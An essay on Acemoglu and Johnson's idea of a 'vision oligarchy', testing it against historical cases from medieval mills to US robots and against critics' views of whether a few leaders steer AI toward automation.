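# Acemoglu and Johnson's "vision oligarchy" and the direction of AI development

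## What Acemoglu and Johnson mean by a vision oligarchy

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use "vision oligarchy" to mean a small group that controls ideas about what technology can and should be. They apply the term to the leaders of today's digital technology industry. Both teach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu is best known for his work with James Robinson on how political and economic institutions make nations rich or poor. Johnson was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2007 and 2008, as the financial crisis built up. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics.

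The book covers technology from medieval windmills to machine learning. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology does not spread prosperity by itself. In the past, it spread prosperity where workers and citizens had enough power to influence which machines employers adopted and who gained from them. Today, they argue, a few technology leaders are steering technology toward automation and surveillance, at the expense of most other people.

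### Who belongs to it and what they control

Near the end of the first chapter, Acemoglu and Johnson use the term for a group of technology leaders with similar backgrounds, outlooks and enthusiasms, and "unfortunately similar blind spots". They call the group an oligarchy because it is small, thinks alike, monopolises social power and disregards the harm it does to people without a voice. Its influence comes from access to the people who govern and an ability to sway public opinion, not from military force.

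Johnson put the point more mildly two years later. When Bruce Edwards (2025), in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, asked whether a Big Tech oligarchy was a real concern, Johnson answered, "Perhaps not oligarchy in the traditional sense," and said the worry was who controls the vision of what technology can and should be. Johnson added that this was nothing personal, since everyone has a perspective, and that the problem was letting "1 or 2 or 10 people" drive the discussion. So a person whose idea of the future other people plan around, rivals and officials included, can belong to the vision oligarchy without holding office or bribing anybody.

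Acemoglu and Johnson use "vision" to mean the problem people set out to solve, the tools they think of, the alternatives they never consider and the way they count the costs. They illustrate it with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen and, half a century later, James Watt worked on engines in which condensing steam leaves a vacuum and air pressure pushes the piston. Because the engineers of the time saw the problem in the same way, they learned quickly from one another, but they also passed over the high-pressure engine, which Jacob Leupold had described in 1720 and which became the standard in the nineteenth century. A vision in this sense determines the direction of technology, meaning which kinds of invention get money and effort, rather than the speed of invention. A very small group can set that direction. In 2018, by Acemoglu and Johnson's account, Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and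 a few other engineers and executives changed what Facebook showed to almost 2.5 billion users without consulting any of them.

A reviewer in the magazine Reason (2023) objected that the book depicts the group as "hegemonic and monolithic". The objection is only partly fair. Acemoglu and Johnson note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk have voiced fears of an uncontrolled superintelligence, while Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Robin Li of the Chinese search company Baidu expect AI to do great good. In their view, these people share a narrower belief that humanity must rely on technology, especially digital technology, to solve its problems, and that those who lose at first will benefit soon enough. People who share that belief can still disagree publicly about the dangers of AI. Evidence that the leaders disagree about what the technology is for would weaken the definition much more. A reviewer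 in The Irish Times (2023) also applied the term to historical elites, such as those who spent the medieval farm surplus on cathedrals. Acemoglu and Johnson speak of a "new" vision oligarchy, which allows for older ones.

### When productivity raises wages, and when it does not

None of this would matter much for wages if every productive technology raised them. "Productivity bandwagon" is Acemoglu and Johnson's term for the belief that every productive technology does raise wages. The reasoning is that a firm that becomes more productive wants to sell more, so it hires. When many firms hire at once, they compete for workers, and wages rise.

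Sometimes higher productivity does lead firms to hire more people, and the hiring raises wages. American car makers employed a few thousand people in 1899 and more than 400,000 by the 1920s, and their expansion raised pay across the economy. But Acemoglu and Johnson think that productivity can also rise without more hiring, and that firms can hire more people without wages rising.

The first link depends on which kind of productivity is meant. Economists usually measure average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers. But an employer deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, the extra output one more worker would bring. Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference with an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous,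 but a second man would add nothing, and the owner could dismiss the first without losing much.

In an invented example, two factories each employ 100 people and make 1,000 chairs a day. Each chair sells for $20 more than its materials cost, and the daily wage is $150. One more worker would add 8 chairs a day, worth $160 after materials, so hiring is barely profitable. Then the first factory installs robots and halves its staff, while the second buys a tool that helps every worker cut and join faster.

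| Invented example | Workers | Chairs a day | Chairs per worker | Chairs one more worker would add | Value of those chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either factory at the start | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | $160 |
| First factory, with robots | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | $40 |
| Second factory, with the tool | 100 | 1,500 | 15 | 12 | $240 |

The first factory has done better by the usual measure, since it has doubled its output per worker. But it has no reason to hire another worker at $150 a day, because that worker would add only $40. The second factory would gain $90 a day from its next recruit, so it has good reason to hire. The first factory's labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, also falls from 75% to 37.5%, although each remaining worker earns the same wage as before.

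Real automation is seldom so extreme. In slides for a 2022 lecture at UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, Acemoglu wrote that when machines take over workers' tasks, marginal productivity "may decline or increase much less" than average productivity. The smaller increase would be compatible with some rise in wages. Offshoring affects workers at home much as automation does, since a firm that moves assembly abroad raises its profits and needs fewer domestic workers.

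Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation did not impoverish workers in the twentieth century mainly because technology also created new tasks, meaning work for people that had not existed before. Henry Ford's assembly lines automated many tasks but also required designers, machine operators, technicians and clerks. More recent examples are network engineers and data analysts. Acemoglu and Johnson add that automation may also lead to hiring if it makes a product so much cheaper that rising sales create jobs in the industry or among its suppliers, as happened in the oil, steel and chemical industries when cars became cheap.

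In the podcast episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) told Acemoglu that new tasks often come from machines too. Acemoglu agreed, denied being against automation, and said that the danger lies in automating quickly while creating few new tasks. In his view, automation reliably lowers the labour share in the firms and sectors that adopt it, but may raise or lower wages. This position is more defensible than dividing machines into good and bad ones, but it is harder to apply, because a single technology can both automate tasks and create new ones, and judging its direction requires measuring both effects. Acemoglu conceded that his earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo had no very good measure of new tasks, and credited David Autor and co-authors with better data.

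The worst case for workers is what Acemoglu and Johnson call so-so automation, which displaces people but saves little. Their example is the self-checkout kiosk, which largely hands the cashier's job to the customer. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a supermarket costs $10 million a year to run, including stock. The owner replaces ten cashiers, who cost $40,000 each, with kiosks that cost $200,000 a year, and so saves $200,000, or 2%. If the owner passes all of that on to customers, a $50 basket costs $49, and hardly anyone buys more food because of the $1 saving. Shoppers have $200,000 to spend elsewhere, enough to pay five cashiers' wages, but ten cashiers have lost their jobs. Building and servicing the kiosks also provides some work, which softens the result a little. If a machine removed the same ten jobs but cut the shop's costs by 20%, for example by also ending waste, shoppers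 would have $2 million to spend elsewhere, enough to pay fifty such wages.

Worker surveillance belongs in the same category, since it may raise output slightly but mainly gets more effort out of people for the same pay or less.

The second link in the chain is pay. An employer may not pay more even where an extra worker is worth more. In a June 2023 talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, Acemoglu named two conditions for shared prosperity: technology that makes workers more productive, and institutions and ideas that give them a chance to benefit. The second chair factory shows why the first condition is not enough. It could pay up to $240 for its next worker. If it keeps paying $150, wages fall to half of its value added. Paying $225 would bring them back to three quarters.

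Where the wage falls between those figures depends on a fairly ordinary kind of power. Acemoglu and Johnson give three reasons why it may stay low. First, slave owners could force people to work more without offering pay. Second, employers without competitors don't have to raise wages to attract workers, and in eighteenth-century Britain workers who left for a better job often went to jail. The third reason, which they think is the most important now, is that large firms earn rents, or profits well above the normal return on capital, and workers have to negotiate for a share. Baseball players in the 1950s and 1960s earned little while television money poured into the clubs, and their pay rose once they found ways to bargain. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "countervailing powers" for unions, civic groups and regulators that can check business leaders in this way.

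### How a vision prevails without force

If technology that helps workers can raise output as much as automation does, or more, profit-seeking firms ought to buy it without any prompting. Acemoglu and Johnson have two replies. First, managers like automation and monitoring partly because these strengthen their control and weaken labour, whatever the effect on output. Second, managers can be wrong together. Once everyone in business believes that a company must have AI, companies will invest in it even where organising the work differently would serve them better. *Economists Being Economists*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes how much this second reply rests on persuasion and asks who the book's persuaded "we" are, since Acemoglu and Johnson presumably do not count themselves.

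In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, persuasion starts with commercial success. People who have built hugely profitable companies seem to understand the future, and they tell a simple story in which ever more capable machines bring abundance. Journalists, politicians, academics and other executives listen to them and repeat it. Johnson told Edwards that the industry was enjoying "unparalleled power, prestige, and access", and compared this with officials' deference to bankers before the crash of 2008. People who are listened to gain status and money, which bring them a larger audience. This effect is even stronger in technology, because the choices that advocates of the vision favour also make them richer.

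The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Book review*, thought that calling this power was a fundamental mistake in the book. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, and add that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith replied that on this definition every outcome would be due to power, so the word merely renames "whatever caused an outcome to happen". The definition also puts a slaveholder, who compels people, in the same category as an entrepreneur who wins an argument in an open society. Smith thought that grouping them together neither improved understanding nor offered a remedy. The vision also seemed less dominant to Smith, who found warnings about AI everywhere, even at San Francisco dance parties.

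Within days of reading this, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) replied in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* that Smith had missed the argument. Smith had written that Acemoglu and Johnson attributed the success of techno-optimism to luck. Farrell quoted passages in which they say that institutions, money and personal networks determine who gets to persuade, and that people tend to imitate those who seem successful. Some people are therefore systematically more likely to be heard than others, whatever the merit of what they say, and this asymmetry is power. Farrell's example was Smith, whose many subscribers make Smith far more likely to change minds than an anonymous commenter. Farrell granted that the effect of such influence in a given case is very hard to prove, but pointed to research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu on American judges who attended free-market seminars,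 funded by right-wing foundations, at pleasant resorts. The seminars had measurable long-term effects on the judges' decisions, and some effect on colleagues who had not attended.

Smith and Farrell returned to the dispute in 2026, when Smith republished the review and Farrell responded with a post that was largely the old one. This time, in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, Smith conceded that rich people can pay to broadcast their ideas and might use the proceeds to do it again, which is "certainly worth worrying about". Smith thought Acemoglu and Johnson's argument would be stronger if it covered only paid persuasion. But they count any persuasion as power, even by someone with a convincing idea and no money or position, and Smith still found this circular. Smith also argued that Americans had embraced the technology industry because they liked the iPhone, not because of what the industry's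 leaders said. Smith predicted that popular fear of AI and its data centres would defeat the industry however much it spent.

Smith is right that the definition, as it stands, cannot be tested. But the thesis needs only Farrell's narrower claim that wealth, connections and prestige get some people a hearing that the quality of their ideas would not. Research like the study of the judges can test that claim, though the study bears mainly on paid persuasion, which Smith now concedes, and much less on prestige that nobody bought.

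The iPhone is good evidence against the claim that advertising tricked the public into buying phones. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Johnson, whose main concern is with machines at work. Customers chose to buy the iPhone, whereas welders and cashiers had no say over the robots and kiosks brought into their workplaces. Smith's prediction of a backlash is a more serious challenge, because Farrell holds that it will be very difficult for ideas to spread if a well-connected elite dislikes them, and distrust of AI has spread widely. This does not refute Farrell, since some of the best-known warnings came from inside that elite, but it suggests that a vision oligarchy can set the terms of a debate without winning it.

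The thesis therefore depends on whether history supports it, whether it describes AI today, and whether anyone can change AI's direction.

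## What the historical cases show

Most of *Power and Progress* is history, which Acemoglu and Johnson use to argue that productive inventions have often done little or nothing for the people who worked with them. They also argue that this happened partly because a small elite decided what the inventions were for. This second claim is much harder to establish, because workers can also lose out when somebody holds them by force, or when ordinary employers with no grand vision of the future buy whatever machine saves them the most money.

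### Medieval mills and the cotton gin

Better ploughs, crop rotation and mills made medieval farming more productive, but Acemoglu and Johnson hold that peasants, who were close to 90% of the population, gained almost nothing. In *Daron Acemoglu on Technology, Inequality, and Power*, Acemoglu told the physicist Sean Carroll that this was because big landowners and the upper clergy controlled the windmills. They forbade people to use any alternative and then set the price of milling.

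The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the TLS (2023), rejected the claim that a small elite took most of the extra output. Peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, the plague of the 1340s, so elites could not keep them at subsistence level. Wages fell again more than a century later because the population grew, not because lords had restored feudalism. Seabright worries that blaming elites for every bad outcome makes it harder to see which remedy fits which problem. He has a point about the limits of the lords' power, but wage gains after a plague that made labour scarce don't show that windmills helped peasants. Elites did say they were serving the common good, as Acemoglu told Carroll, but the milling monopoly rested on law and force, so peasants had to use the lord's mill whether or not they believed it.

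Coercion is even more obvious in the American South. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1794 separated fibre from seed, and Southern cotton output rose from 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to 167.5 million in 1820. Enslavers took the gains and drove enslaved people harder. David Murphy, in Open Letters Review's *Power and Progress by Daron Acemoglu & Simon Johnson*, fairly asked who would ever have expected a slave or a serf to benefit. The productivity bandwagon assumes that employers compete for workers who are free to leave. The cotton gin case shows what happens without that freedom, so it is relevant to Acemoglu and Johnson's argument about institutions, but it provides little evidence about the influence of a vision.

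### Handloom weavers and factory discipline

Much of the American cotton went to Lancashire, where machines had cut the work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who worked at home on handlooms and prospered from about 1780 to 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) traces what happened to them afterwards, using wages in old pence (240 to the pound sterling).

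| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly wage | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly wage | 121d | 124d |

Weavers' real wages more than halved in these fourteen years, to about a quarter of their level in the best years. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom and weavers' lack of any means to resist. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. In 1819 the authorities broke up a huge reform meeting in Manchester by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and Acemoglu and Johnson think this was probably because of what was happening to the weavers.

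The dates only partly fit this explanation. Average pay in the cotton industry had already fallen from 200d to 150d by 1815, yet factories employed only about 3,000 weavers in 1813, against more than 200,000 at handlooms. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Something else must have started the fall. One possible cause is that weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so the trade kept growing while its pay collapsed. The power loom came into wide use in the 1820s and removed any chance of recovery.

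Weavers may also have been unusual. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), estimated that between 1770 and 1820 real earnings across Britain rose by 11.6% and output per worker by 15.9%. The gap widened over the next two decades but was small again by 1850. Crafts also disputed that workers' share of national income fell. That share is the average wage divided by output per worker, with both valued at the same prices. The historian Robert Allen had adjusted wages for the cost of living, but the prices of British products, such as cotton cloth for export, were falling relative to the cost of living. When Crafts adjusted wages for the price of national output instead, labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had estimated a fall to 44.4%. The share going to profits also rose, at the expense of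 landlords rather than workers.

By Crafts's figures, then, there was little growth for workers to miss out on. Population was also growing so fast that, judging by earlier periods, wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Other historians are gloomier about wages, and the Economics Observatory, a British research site, describes a significant fall in the later eighteenth century. But it too dates the take-off in productivity from about 1820. The weavers' losses are not seriously disputed, but the early Industrial Revolution is a much weaker example than the book suggests of a whole country growing rich while its workers did not.

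Smith adds that the same kind of machinery has had very different effects elsewhere. Wages in China soared while it made most of the world's clothes, and incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. But both countries sold to a world market and drew workers from farms, whereas the power loom competed with craftsmen already in the trade. Even so, the Chinese case is awkward for Acemoglu and Johnson, because China has no independent unions and its garment workers' pay still rose.

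Acemoglu and Johnson illustrate the role of vision with Jeremy Bentham's panopticon of 1791, a circular prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. His brother Samuel had first devised it to let a few supervisors watch many workers. Nobody built the original version, and employers did not rush to copy it, but they did impose close supervision and workdays of up to fourteen hours. One weaver told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that if employers wanted machines, "they must find iron boys to mind them". Acemoglu told Carroll that the new industrialists, many of them children of artisans or teachers, felt they deserved their success and looked down on their workers.

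No doubt many did, but mill owners hardly needed Bentham to make them want more work for less pay. Johnson himself told Evan Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*, that skilled weavers did well out of mechanised spinning and badly out of mechanised weaving. Nothing suggests that the owners' vision had changed in between. They wanted profit both times, and the outcomes differed because spinning machines made yarn for the weavers, while weaving machines replaced them. The law then prevented the weavers who lost out from bargaining.

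### Ferdinand de Lesseps at Suez and Panama

Ferdinand de Lesseps is a much better example of a vision doing harm, because at Panama he had no forced labour and had to persuade people. Lesseps was a retired French diplomat who had befriended Mohammed Said when Said was a teenager. In 1854 Said, by then the ruler of Egypt, gave him permission to dig a canal at Suez. Lesseps wanted the canal at sea level because locks, the gated chambers that lift and lower boats, would slow the ships down.

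The project nearly failed more than once. When investors outside France showed little interest, Said bought the leftover shares. Some 60,000 Egyptian peasants at a time did the early digging as forced labour, for less than half the market wage. After Lesseps lost most of these workers in 1864, two French engineers, Paul Borel and Alexandre Lavalley, built better dredgers, which removed about three quarters of the 74 million cubic metres dug for the main canal. The canal opened in 1869. By 1880 the shares had more than quadrupled in value, and Lesseps was a national hero.

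Success at Suez convinced Ferdinand de Lesseps that canals should have no locks. He also expected that money could be found when it ran short, that "men of genius" would invent whatever the diggers needed, and that doctors would contain disease as they had contained cholera at Suez. But the Panama route crossed a mountain range nowhere less than 300 feet high and a river that flooded. An expert later estimated that digging down to sea level would have taken about two centuries.

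The estimated cost of Lesseps's canal fell even as the estimated excavation grew. An international congress in Paris put the cost at 1.2 billion francs in 1879. A technical commission that travelled to Panama with Lesseps raised the estimated excavation from 45 to 75 million cubic metres but lowered the cost to 847 million francs. On the boat out of Panama, Lesseps cut it again to just over 650 million, and then raised only 300 million from shareholders. In the end the French dug out at least 50 million cubic metres and the Americans another 259 million, without getting anywhere near sea level.

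Many people saw the danger. At the Paris congress, an American group argued for a route through Nicaragua, with locks. Lesseps had handpicked many of the delegates but was still losing the debate when he spoke, without notes, and promised that Panama would be easier than Suez. A majority voted with him. His company later spent more than 1.5 million francs on favourable press coverage, and French politicians took bribes to keep quiet about its finances. Lesseps visited Panama in the dry season, so he missed the floods and mudslides. He ignored his own staff for years, dismissed reports of sickness as lies spread by his enemies, and announced after an earthquake in 1882 that there would be no more earthquakes.

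Yellow fever and malaria killed workers from the first summer. An estimated 22,000 died between 1881 and 1889, about 5,000 of them French and most of the others West Indian. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, European armies already knew how to reduce deaths in the tropics to perhaps a tenth of this, but their methods would have slowed the digging. Lesseps gave in and accepted locks in October 1887, but by then investors had lost patience. A bond issue failed at the end of 1888 and the company collapsed.

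The Americans who built the Panama Canal from 1904 to 1914 started with nearly the same railway and dredging equipment as the French and made many of the same mistakes, including setting off a yellow fever epidemic. But when things went wrong, they replaced the people in charge. They flooded the highlands to make an artificial lake and used locks to raise ships to it, much as the French engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay had proposed at the Paris congress. The comparison is unfair to Lesseps on disease, since the Americans had learned about mosquitoes in Cuba, but it counts heavily against him on the locks. Even The Roots of Progress, a blog that champions technological progress, blames the French failure on "sentiment and blind faith" and a plan copied from Suez.

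Acemoglu and Johnson call Lesseps's vision for the Panama Canal a "colossal failure". Smith takes the phrase to mean the project as a whole, and objects that the canal has made Panama much richer than its Central American neighbours. He is right that they leave out Panama's later prosperity, but the Americans built the canal that produced it, using the locks Lesseps had refused.

The case has other limits. Lesseps had been just as stubborn at Suez, where the sceptics turned out to be wrong, so nobody could have told a good vision from a bad one by how confident he was. The worst harm at Suez came from forced labour. At Panama the investors lost their money too, which makes it an odd model for an industry whose leaders are supposed to profit at everyone else's expense. Johnson drew a more modest lesson on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's podcast *Our Thousand-Year Struggle over Technology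 and Prosperity*, where he called it a warning about "letting visionaries have all the power" when nobody can challenge them.

### Car factories and the postwar decades

Acemoglu and Johnson also use cases in which workers did well, chiefly American car-making. They credit electrified factories, such as Henry Ford's Rouge plant, with raising marginal productivity and creating new tasks. Unions then won workers a share of the gains, notably after the United Auto Workers' strike of 1937. Acemoglu told Carroll that wages in the industrialised world grew faster than national income in the three decades or so after the Second World War.

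The book praises Ford as a pioneer of a "more cooperative relationship" with workers, but Smith points out that Ford hired thugs to gun down union organisers. This seriously undermines the book's portrait of Ford but does less damage to its theory. If Ford fought the unions and car workers prospered anyway, countervailing power matters all the more. The case does weaken the idea that good technology comes from a generous vision, since Ford's factories created jobs because Ford wanted to sell cars.

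Smith's more fundamental objection is that technologies credited with creating work also replaced it. Electricity created industries but replaced candle-makers and a great deal of housework. The telegraph needed operators but put messengers out of work. American manufacturers used machines so that unskilled people could do skilled jobs, roughly as British mill owners had done. Smith argues that unless somebody counts the tasks gained and lost, we are only inferring from rising wages that the technology was the right sort. The postwar decades are especially hard to interpret because strong unions and plentiful new tasks came together, and we cannot tell from the history alone how much each contributed.

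### Robots and wages in the United States since 1980

The data are better for recent decades. In a 2020 study of industrial robots, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local US labour markets from 1990 to 2007. Some places had far more jobs than others in industries that were adopting robots, such as car-making. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

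In a 2022 study, they divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as sex, age and education, and worked out how much each group had depended on routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Between 1980 and 2016, the most exposed groups' wages fell behind those of other groups, and this relative decline accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure.

Smith counters the robot study with research from Canada, Spain and Japan that found more jobs at companies that adopted robots. A study of Japanese nursing homes also found more jobs, though existing nurses worked shorter hours and so earned less. Smith describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's study as another comparison of companies, but it compared places, which can give a different result. Suppose a factory buys robots, cuts its prices and hires 100 people, while competitors in the same area lose customers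 to it and dismiss 150. Someone studying only the factory would conclude that robots create jobs, even though the area as a whole lost 50. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in French manufacturing, where firms with robots expanded, their competitors shrank, and employment in the industry fell overall.

That answers the company studies, but not the other evidence Smith cites. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann also studied American local labour markets, using patents to measure automation, and found that it increased employment, though not everywhere. A 2022 review of research on all kinds of automation, which Smith also cites, concluded that new jobs outweighed the jobs lost. Robots are only a small part of digital technology. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own results, investment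 in information technology generally had either no effect or a positive effect on jobs and wages. This is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that digital technologies became "the graveyard of shared prosperity".

The inequality study is stronger evidence, but it mainly concerns relative pay, and a group can fall behind others while its own wages rise. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us about Technology and Work* goes further, stating that automation since 1980 lowered the real wages of affected workers. Acemoglu and Johnson co-direct the initiative. Smith replies that average hourly pay, including benefits, has kept rising since 1973, but more slowly because productivity growth slowed. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that productivity growth has been disappointing, and partly blame so-so automation.

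Neither study can show why firms bought the machines. Acemoglu and Johnson point to a change of outlook among executives, and quote Milton Friedman's 1970 doctrine that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. The doctrine may have encouraged some of them, but a car maker that could weld more cheaply with a robot had enough reason to buy one anyway.

### How far the history supports the thesis

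The cases show that workers do not automatically share in the gains from new technology. The weavers' experience disproves any general rule that productive machines raise the wages of the people who work alongside them, and the mills and the cotton gin show how completely the powerful can keep the gains when workers cannot leave. This is a weaker claim than saying that elite visions determine which technology is chosen. In the framework of Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025), a society can change the distribution of gains either by sharing out the proceeds of a given technology differently or by choosing another technology. Most of the book's history concerns the first. Smith could not find an example in it of a union or government pushing a company toward a different technology for the sake of workers. When American unions bargained over new machines in the 1960s, they asked for training.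 Acemoglu and Johnson's best examples of redirected research, renewable energy and HIV, come from outside the workplace.

Panama is the exception because we know what the alternative was, who proposed it and who persuaded the congress to reject it. A comparable case against today's technology leaders would need the same kind of evidence.

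## Whether a few people are steering AI toward automation and surveillance

Acemoglu and Johnson accuse the computer industry's leaders of choosing machines that replace and watch people. Their alternative is "machine usefulness", which means judging machines by how much they help people, not by how well they imitate them. J. C. R. Licklider, a pioneer of the internet, proposed something similar in 1960, when he hoped that people and computers would work as close partners and think in ways that neither could manage alone.

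### The charge in 2023 and in 2026

Acemoglu and Johnson call the AI industry's founding vision the "AI illusion". It prizes machine intelligence and leaves big decisions to experts. Their 2023 essay *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, adapted from the book, describes companies whose staff believe that geniuses work there for the common good and so should decide for everyone else.

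Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people who think this way readily take data without asking. Without permission, Facebook changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to see how their friends' emotions affected them. Google expanded Google Books and Google Maps first and hoped that objections would fade. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million pictures for training image recognition, gathered private photos from the internet without the consent of the people who took them or appeared in them. AI also lets managers monitor workers more closely, which Acemoglu and Johnson expect to push wages down.

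Acemoglu restated the charge in July 2026 in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay for the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI. By then his main target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any mental work a person can. Acemoglu thinks that in pursuing AGI, the leading developers are forcing AI to mimic human intelligence, which is very different. People learn from a few examples, by trial and error and from each other, while AI models find patterns in enormous amounts of data. The two kinds of intelligence can be combined, for example in a program that predicts where a pupil will struggle and tells the teacher.

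Acemoglu gives four causes for the AI industry's obsession with automation. The big companies already have businesses built on selling software and advertising, and a few firms dominate the market and keep newcomers out. The industry is also ideologically attached to superhuman machines, and its leaders underrate human skill. Acemoglu is blunter in Fortune (2026), where he says the companies that run the largest AI data centres fit the "extractive" mould almost perfectly, with concentrated ownership, influence over their regulators and a business built on taking people's data and attention.

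### How much vision explains

Two of these causes concern money and two concern belief. In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that, compared with the profit motive, the AI illusion had played "an equally important role", but they offered no way to weigh the two. One way to compare them is to ask what a profit-seeking company with no opinion about superhuman machines would do.

A program that helps workers would often cost as many jobs as one that replaces them, whether or not its developers hold an ideology. Suppose an insurer has ten clerks and a fixed number of claims to settle. A program that settles a tenth of the claims by itself saves one salary. A program that makes every clerk 11% faster also saves one salary, because nine clerks can now do the work of ten. The seller can charge the same for both programs, and a clerk may lose a job with either. The second program is better for the clerks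 only if the insurer can find more customers.

Acemoglu's own example of a wasted technology also points to market structure. In 1997 a small company, Dragon Systems, released a program that turned natural speech into text with about 95% accuracy. Acemoglu, who had injured both arms by typing, has used it ever since. In 2000 a Belgian company bought Dragon and went bankrupt within months. The next owner shifted its focus from consumers to hospitals and businesses, as did Microsoft, which bought that owner in 2022. Acemoglu thinks speech recognition on personal computers is only slightly better today than in 2000. Fraud, bankruptcy and a change of market explain the slow progress well enough, and nobody involved was pursuing superhuman machines.

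Belief explains other cases better. Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet as an academic, before working at Google, so advertising revenue cannot explain the decision to take the pictures without asking. In another example, which Acemoglu gave Cowen, Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German car makers redesigned jobs and created new tasks when they brought in robots, but American companies did not. All of them wanted profit, so profit alone cannot explain the difference. But the countries also differ in their unions, training and employment customs, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those from the effects of managers' vision.

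Vision probably matters most in research. A company could make money from many specialised tools, and Acemoglu told Cowen that China does more of this than the United States. The American labs have bet mainly on general systems, and justifying a bet that large takes a strong belief about the future. Once a general system exists, employers need no motive beyond cutting costs to use it for automation. Calling vision "equally important" therefore seems about right for the labs but too strong for offices and factories.

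### Whether control is narrow

Johnson told Edwards in 2025 that 95% of the money spent on developing AI seemed to be going to the United States, 3% to Europe and 2% to the rest of the world. He left out China, America's main rival, because nobody knows what it spends. The figures also compare countries, whereas a vision oligarchy consists of people. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) is more relevant because it covers decisions made by a few companies. By Bloomberg's count, the boards of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had approved that much in future spending, though the total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

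A small number of people also decide how the models behave. The economist Joshua Gans accepts this point, though he disagrees with Acemoglu about much else. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) wrote that a human always chooses a machine-learning system's goal. Lab staff therefore impose their preferences on the models and, through them, on the public, who may not notice.

The lawyer Corbin Barthold has objected that technology leaders face hostile media and rival centres of power. Acemoglu's career supports the objection. He has a Nobel Prize and, as the Dhaka Courier noted, set out his policies for AI in Nature in August 2026. An oligarchy that controlled public debate would hardly allow its best-known critic such a platform. However, Acemoglu and Johnson care mainly about changing what companies build, which is harder than being heard.

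Competition among AI developers is a stronger objection. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that a new OpenAI model had roughly tied the record on Epoch's AI capability index, eight days after Anthropic released the model that set it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, come from China and are only some months behind the leading public models. Cowen asked Acemoglu why anyone should fear centralised power in such a market, when the gains would go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

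Acemoglu saw a real possibility that companies will copy one another's models cheaply and that the profits will go to chip makers such as Nvidia or to sellers of applications. He put the chance at about 30%, adding that he was "just making it up". When Cowen suggested 95%, Acemoglu replied that investors value the leading labs as if a few will take the whole market, and that the United States and China compete as if only one can win. The valuations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they reflect what investors hope for, and investors in rival labs cannot all be right. Acemoglu said he was undecided.

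Competition can lower prices without producing a variety of aims, and the labs are racing to build much the same kind of machine. Acemoglu and Johnson say that the engineers of Watt's day also competed, yet all of them passed over high-pressure steam. Open models do not change this much, since their makers mostly follow the same approach. They do let a hospital or a trade school adapt a model to its own purposes, which reduces the labs' control. But downloadable models may be further behind the labs' best models than they look. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

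So a small group of hostile rivals controls the development of the most advanced AI, but thousands of employers decide for themselves how to use it.

### Whether AI is going toward automation

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition clearly states what Acemoglu and Johnson object to. Sellers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use similar language. In remarks to MIT Technology Review that MIT republished, Acemoglu said that companies market agents as replacements for people, which he called "a losing proposition".

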